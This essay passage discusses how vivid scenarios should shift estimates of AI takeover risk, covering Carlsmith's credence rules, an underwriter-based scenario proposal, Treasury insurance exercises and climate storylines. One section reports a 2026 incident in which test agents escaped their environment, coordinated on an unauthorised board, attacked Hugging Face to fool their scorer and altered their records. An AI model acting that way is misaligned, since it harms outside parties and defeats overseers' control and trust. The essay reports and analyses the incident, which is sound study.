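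Some people should expect to become more worried even though they think that all will be well. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is one, she has a one in ten chance of dying, so her overall risk is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then be 10 per cent. She can expect this small rise without having made a mistake, but a rise to 50 per cent would need some other explanation.

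When someone expects their credence to rise later, whether they should raise it now depends on whether their present or later self has better judgment. Carlsmith accepts that someone who is afraid of flying, and knows that a crash will seem likely once she is on board, should not raise her estimate beforehand. With AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. This is reasonable when the later self can observe what a real system does. But a story gives its reader no new observations of the world, so he is more like the nervous passenger, unless the story gave him an argument or a possibility that he can still defend the next day.

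The rule also assumes that the earlier credence was a considered one. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then one in 10⁴⁰, and her questioner accuses her of an astonishing change of mind, but she had no settled credence to change. Similarly, a person who finds that an old figure was careless should correct it, even by more than the rule would allow. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates vary with what they are thinking about at the time. If so, the reader might do better to make new estimates on several different days than to trust either his morning estimate or his evening one.

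*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, describes what happened when its writer began to feel what they already believed about death and AI, and reports drawbacks as well as benefits. These drawbacks are a practical reason not to force the feeling, but they don't affect what the credence should be, since a person can correct a credence without frightening herself.

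### What an actual break-in adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week later. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

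A few years earlier this would have made a good scenario, but it actually happened and no author chose how it would end, so it is evidence of the same kind as the eclipse observation of 1919. It shows that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack an outside company without anyone asking them to. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, concluded from it in Fortune (2026) that systems used only inside a company can endanger people outside it. The event also counts against the premise that a developer would notice at once. Because the agents altered records of what they had done, it is evidence that such systems will sometimes conceal their behaviour.

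How far the Hugging Face incident should move someone's credence in an AI takeover depends on what they expected beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander writes that such things had gone from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Suppose two people both start with a credence of 2 per cent. The first thought a break-in of this kind was 95 per cent likely if a takeover is coming and 90 per cent likely if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is 1.06, so she should move to 2.1 per cent. The second put the figures at 50 and 5 per cent. His ratio is 10, so he should move to about 17 per cent. If the first person also moves to 17 per cent, she is making the mistake Carlsmith describes.

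The event leaves open whether AI systems will pursue power for purposes of their own, which is the central step in most takeover stories. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says the agents had not gone rogue but had cheated at a task. The later analysis broadly supports him. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The event is therefore weaker evidence for that central step than the word "rogue" suggests, though a system can still do great harm while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

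The attack also doesn't show what would happen under ordinary conditions. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and that these might have prevented the attack. One event is also not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed smaller incidents in their own tests, so the attack was not a freak occurrence, but nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ran without an incident.

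Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by Platformer, read much more into the incident, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Even if she is right, being more than halfway to a takeover doesn't make one more than 50% likely. A climber more than halfway up a mountain may still have little chance of reaching the top if the hardest part is last. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, stayed closer to the evidence when he told CBS News that the world does not currently know how to build such agents safely.

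Companies and commentators also choose how to tell a true story. According to Lawfare, admirers of AI saw the break-in as proof of how capable the models had become, while people who fear extinction saw it as partial vindication. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, published before the detailed reports, the computer scientist John Thickstun argued that OpenAI gains from presenting its technology as dangerous because investors will infer that it is also powerful. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complains that observers accepted the industry's version too quickly, and says that the agents were poorly restricted rather than cheating. The findings about the scorer make that second claim hard to accept.

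Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI's interest is a poor reason to doubt the event, though it is a good reason to discount the adjectives OpenAI used. Selection could also make such events seem rarer than they are. Alexander asks how often similar things have happened without the public hearing of them, if OpenAI came forward only because investigators were about to find out.

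### Questions to put to a scenario

- Could its author have written it just as well if the outcome were very unlikely?
- Who chose this story, and what happened to the attempts that failed or ended differently?
- Is the route new to the reader, or a version of one that he had already counted?
- If it is new, how much credence does that kind of route deserve by itself?
- Does the outcome follow from what he believed before reading, and if so, would he sooner accept it or give up one of those beliefs?
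- Has the story refuted a reason he had for thinking the outcome unlikely, and what would his credence have been without that reason?
- Could he have predicted the change in his credence before he began, and will he still be able to defend it next week?
- Has any part of it actually happened, and which step does that event support?

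## Separating the writing of scenarios from the estimating of their probability

Someone who writes a scenario is badly placed to answer most of these questions, because she has worked hard to make each event follow from the last. An obvious remedy is to have someone else judge its probability. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose making this division of labour permanent for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. One group would write detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, would estimate each scenario's probability and the losses it would cause. Decision-makers would combine the results, publish them, and ask for another scenario.

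The four Harvard researchers worry mainly about people who plan only for what has already happened. Following the writer Nassim Taleb, they call this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could occur. Kates's flood managers, who found it hard to imagine a larger flood than any they had seen, are an example. The researchers also think their procedure could restrain exaggerated fears, but whether it does depends on how underwriters react to a frightening story.

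### The car bomb in Atlanta

Their model case is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses. Treasury collects data from participating insurers every year, and each collection includes a new imaginary attack, according to the Federal Register (2026).

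The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) describes a scenario in which a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries north-east. Treasury also specified the street corner and the boundaries of the contaminated area. Insurers had to project their losses under the policies in force at that moment and divide them between themselves, their reinsurers and the government. The projected losses total about $10.1 billion.

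Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was. The exact event had a probability of zero, because its date had passed before insurers received the form and everyone knew that no such bomb had exploded. Using a past date let insurers look up which policies had been in force that morning.

The form for the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) follows the same pattern. In its scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while their malware disables a large cloud provider. Treasury states how much damage to assume at each distance from the crash, what share of insured workers die, and how quickly the cloud services return. The form has spaces for several kinds of loss but no space for the probability of the attack.

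The U.S. Treasury uses simulation to estimate the probabilities of some attacks. According to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers usually learn about a risk from past claims, but there have been too few terrorism claims for that. Treasury therefore used software to simulate cyberattacks 10,000 times on an artificial set of policies. For a ransomware attack on an email provider, it estimated that losses to a group of 23 small insurers would reach $51.6 million about once in 20 years and $1.7 billion about once in 1,000 years. These frequencies depend on the software's assumptions and were not estimated by underwriters reading a scenario.

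Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that Treasury's Atlanta exercise is mainly about losses. But in their own procedure the underwriters also estimate probabilities, and Carpenter and colleagues write as if the exercise had already separated that task from writing scenarios. The exercise is a good precedent for asking what a specified attack would cost, but not for asking how likely the attack is, which is the judgment that a compelling story can distort.

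### How the model works

The proposal includes a mathematical model that sorts catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. When someone describes an event in a new scenario, the event moves from the third group to the second. If it then occurs, it moves to the first. Events never move back, because the model assumes that people record every scenario and forget none.

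Suppose that a port has had two serious fires in 40 years, each costing $30 million. In the model, the total loss over any period is the sum of the losses from however many catastrophes arrive during it:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Both the number of events, N, and the size of each loss, Z, are random. Events arrive at a steady average rate, λ, however long it has been since the last one. If the average loss per event is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The port has had 2 fires in 40 years, or 0.05 a year, so at an average loss of $30 million per fire, the expected loss from fires is 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million a year.

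No ship has ever hit the bridge that carries the only road to the port, so the observed rate of such collisions is zero. The scenario writers describe one, and the underwriters estimate that it has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $200 million, which is an expected loss of $2 million a year. The model's estimator, which Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate, adds this imagined risk to the observed risk of $1.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million a year.

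An analyst who commissions no scenarios might still think of some of these risks. If π is the share of the imagined risk that she takes into account anyway, her estimate differs from the other one by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ and ξ are the underwriters' figures for the imagined event. If π is 0.25, the difference is −0.75 × $2 million, so her estimate is $1.5 million lower.

She will also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. If every fire costs $30 million and every collision $200 million, the standard deviation of the port's annual loss is about $6.7 million for fires alone and about $21 million for fires and collisions together. A port needs to know this to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

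### When imagined events improve the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues call the analyst's shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate rather than the true expected loss, so the formula gives −$1.5 million even if the underwriters are badly wrong. If ships really hit bridges like this one only once in 1,000 years, the true expected loss is $1.7 million ($1.5 million for fires plus $0.2 million for collisions). The estimate that includes the scenario is then $1.8 million too high, while an estimate from history alone is only $0.2 million too low.

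If the figure for fires is right, leaving out collisions makes the total too low by their true expected loss. Including them makes the total wrong by the difference between the underwriters' figure and the true one. So including the imagined risk brings the total closer to the truth only if the underwriters' figure is less than twice the true figure. The port may still prefer to err on the high side, since running out of money could be worse than holding too much. For an event that nobody has seen, an estimate could easily be ten times too high, as the depositor's estimate of her bank's failure was.

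The model rules out this kind of error by assumption. When the researchers allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, they assume that the mistakes average out to zero, which makes the total less precise but doesn't bias it. They also assume that an analyst without scenarios cannot judge the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. These assumptions almost guarantee that the procedure will do better. The researchers later claim that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios, but the port is a counterexample.

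The model's other assumptions matter less. It treats catastrophes as independent, although one can cause another, as when damage to a power grid disrupts financial markets. The researchers admit this and think the model could account for such links. They also show that the procedure's advantage shrinks if people learn to notice the same risks without it.

A more serious difficulty is that a scenario about a new kind of catastrophe can only raise the total, because no catastrophe has a negative expected loss. A careful analyst would already have included a margin for events nobody had thought of, and would reduce it when a scenario described one of them. In the model, each scenario does take something away from the unimagined group, but nobody estimates how large that group is, so the published total includes no reduction to offset the new risk.

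### Whether underwriters would stay calm

Independent probability estimates are most clearly useful when scenario writers exaggerate. Suppose the writers add a gas terminal fire to the collision, raising the loss from $200 million to $20 billion. A naive reader who still gives the scenario a 1 in 100 chance will raise the expected loss from $2 million to $200 million a year. Underwriters with no stake in the story can ask how often a collision would cause such a fire, and lower the probability.

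Suppose rewriting a scenario raises the imagined loss from $200 million to $20 billion. To keep the expected loss at $2 million, estimators would have to lower the probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If they were only sceptical enough to lower it to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $20 million, ten times what it was before the rewriting.

In the model, underwriters counteract an alarming narrative because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters give lower frequency estimates for more exaggerated narratives. The researchers do not explain how this happens, but say it would probably depend on the underwriters' experience and expertise. They also consider anxious underwriters, whose inflated estimates push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. An analyst who had never heard the narrative might avoid that mistake. The procedure therefore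 works well in the model with calm underwriters and may do harm with anxious ones, but this does not show which kind real underwriters are.

The paper contains no data on this question, and other evidence gives only limited support. Underwriters have a reason to be careful, since they lose customers if they charge too much and pay claims if they charge too little. But in surveys from the early 1990s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that underwriters wanted higher premiums when a probability was uncertain. This may be a sensible way to set a price, but an underwriter who adds the same safety margin to a probability will overestimate it. Before September 2001, many insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it, and after the attacks many stopped covering it. The attacks had taught them something, but their behaviour doesn't suggest that underwriters judge imagined catastrophes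 well.

Other professionals have reacted to stories much as everyone else does. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break when the question also included an invasion, and Tetlock's most flexible experts gave too much probability to too many scenarios. None of these people were underwriters, who might do better. However, separating the two jobs removes only the author's attachment to her story. The underwriter still has to read and imagine the story, which can make the outcome come to mind more easily and so seem more likely to him.

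Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could choose events with known frequencies, such as ships hitting bridges, give half of a group of underwriters a bare description and the other half a vivid scenario, and compare both sets of estimates with the records. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether their procedure is useful is to try it. But if a trial covers only events that happen once in 1,000 years, nobody will learn from the outcomes whether the estimates were good.

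Even a successful experiment would leave a doubt about the AI takeover in the reader's story. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to make a claim. Underwriters would therefore lack the financial incentive that makes them careful about fires and collisions.

### Exact stories and classes of events

Carpenter and colleagues recommend "thick" narratives, which describe causes in detail and include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Readers can look for places to interrupt the sequence. The government or the AI company could watch for requests to design nerve agents, and security agencies could then check laboratories or warn passengers. Detail is useful for this purpose whether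 or not the scenario is likely.

Rich detail is harder to defend as an aid to estimating probabilities. In the model, a longer narrative makes the underwriters' errors vary less and never shifts their average estimate. But people tend to think a story more probable when it includes a plausible cause, even though each added detail makes the exact story less probable.

A defender could reply that the underwriters are estimating the probability of a class of events, perhaps radioactive car bombs in large American cities. Nobody needs the probability of a bomb on one street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday. The paper is ambiguous on this point, because its formulas assign a rate to each category of risk, but under its instructions the underwriters estimate the probability of the narrative itself.

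Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that such a bomb explodes somewhere in the United States once in 1,000 years on average, and is equally likely in any of 50 cities and on any day. The probability of one in Atlanta on a particular date is

1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/365

or about 1 in 18 million. Multiplying this by the $10.1 billion loss gives an expected loss of about $550, which is far too low because it counts only one city on one day. Multiplying the rate for the whole class by the same loss gives $10.1 million a year. That is probably too high, because few bombs would do as much damage as one in a city centre on a weekday morning. If the average bomb in the class cost $3 billion, the right answer would be $3 million a year.

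To find that average, the writers would have to include bombs that explode at night, in suburbs, or without scattering much material. The procedure's repeated rounds could produce such a range, but writers looking for catastrophes will tend to choose the worst cases, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events. The underwriters would be safer estimating the rate for the class from a bare description before they read the scenarios and estimate the losses. The details would then inform the loss estimate and be less likely to influence the rate estimate.

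Research on nuclear reactors shows why it helps to estimate the probability of an accident separately from its harm. As the U.S. Treasury recounts, a study published in 1957 analyzed three accidents at an imagined reactor about 30 miles from a major city, and estimated that the worst would cause 3,400 deaths and about $7 billion of damage. In 1975 the Rasmussen Report estimated the probabilities of severe accidents systematically. It concluded that accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant. Someone with only a general sense of how dangerous reactors were might have missed both corrections.

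### Climate storylines

Some climate scientists write detailed scenarios and decline to estimate their probability. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out this approach in a 2018 paper in *Climatic Change*. They define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or plausible future events could unfold. They ask what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, but do not estimate how likely the whole storyline is.

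Climate models consistently project a warming world, but their projections of how winds and storm tracks will change in a particular region differ much more. Suppose that half of the models predict 20 per cent more winter rain in a valley and the other half predict 20 per cent less. The average is no change, which none of the models predicts. Counting models doesn't give a trustworthy probability either, because many of them share code and assumptions. The valley's water company may do better to write a wet storyline and a dry one, without assigning probabilities, and check whether its reservoirs can cope with both.

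A storyline can also hold a weather pattern fixed and follow the effects of warming on it. For a flood in the valley, the multiplication rule gives

P(flood) = P(a storm stalls over the valley) × P(flood given that it stalls)

Scientists often know more about how likely a given storm is to cause a flood than about how likely the storm is to occur, partly because air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming. Suppose a storm now stalls over the valley in 10 per cent of winters and causes a flood in 20 per cent of those cases, so the probability of a flood is 2 per cent each winter. If warming raised the 20 per cent to 40 per cent, the storyline would show that a stalled storm had become twice as likely to cause a flood. But the probability of a flood would stay at 2 per cent if warming also halved the number of stalled storms, and would rise to 8 per cent if warming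 doubled it.

Treasury's exercise is closer to a storyline than to the proposal it inspired, because Treasury stipulates the attack and asks only what would follow. People who work this way avoid giving a number that has no basis, and they can work backwards from a weak point to the events that would expose it. However, they cannot tell a town council whether to spend its money on preparing for floods or for heatwaves. Readers may also judge the flood's probability by how easily they can imagine it, without writing down an estimate that others could criticise. An underwriter's estimate may be poor, but others can challenge it and the underwriter can revise it.

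Sometimes a rough probability is enough. Suppose barriers around the port's bridge would cost $1 million a year and prevent the $200 million loss. They pay for themselves on average if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 200 per year. Underwriters who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 100 can still agree that the barriers are worth building, but if some of them say 1 in 1,000, they need to find out who is right.

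This method fails for an AI takeover if someone treats the loss as infinite, because any precaution then seems justified at any probability above zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn against settling policy in this way on the basis of a single imagined disaster. If the loss is enormous but finite, the difference between a probability of one in ten and one in a million matters a great deal. A storyline would not give that probability, and underwriters have no record of estimating it well.
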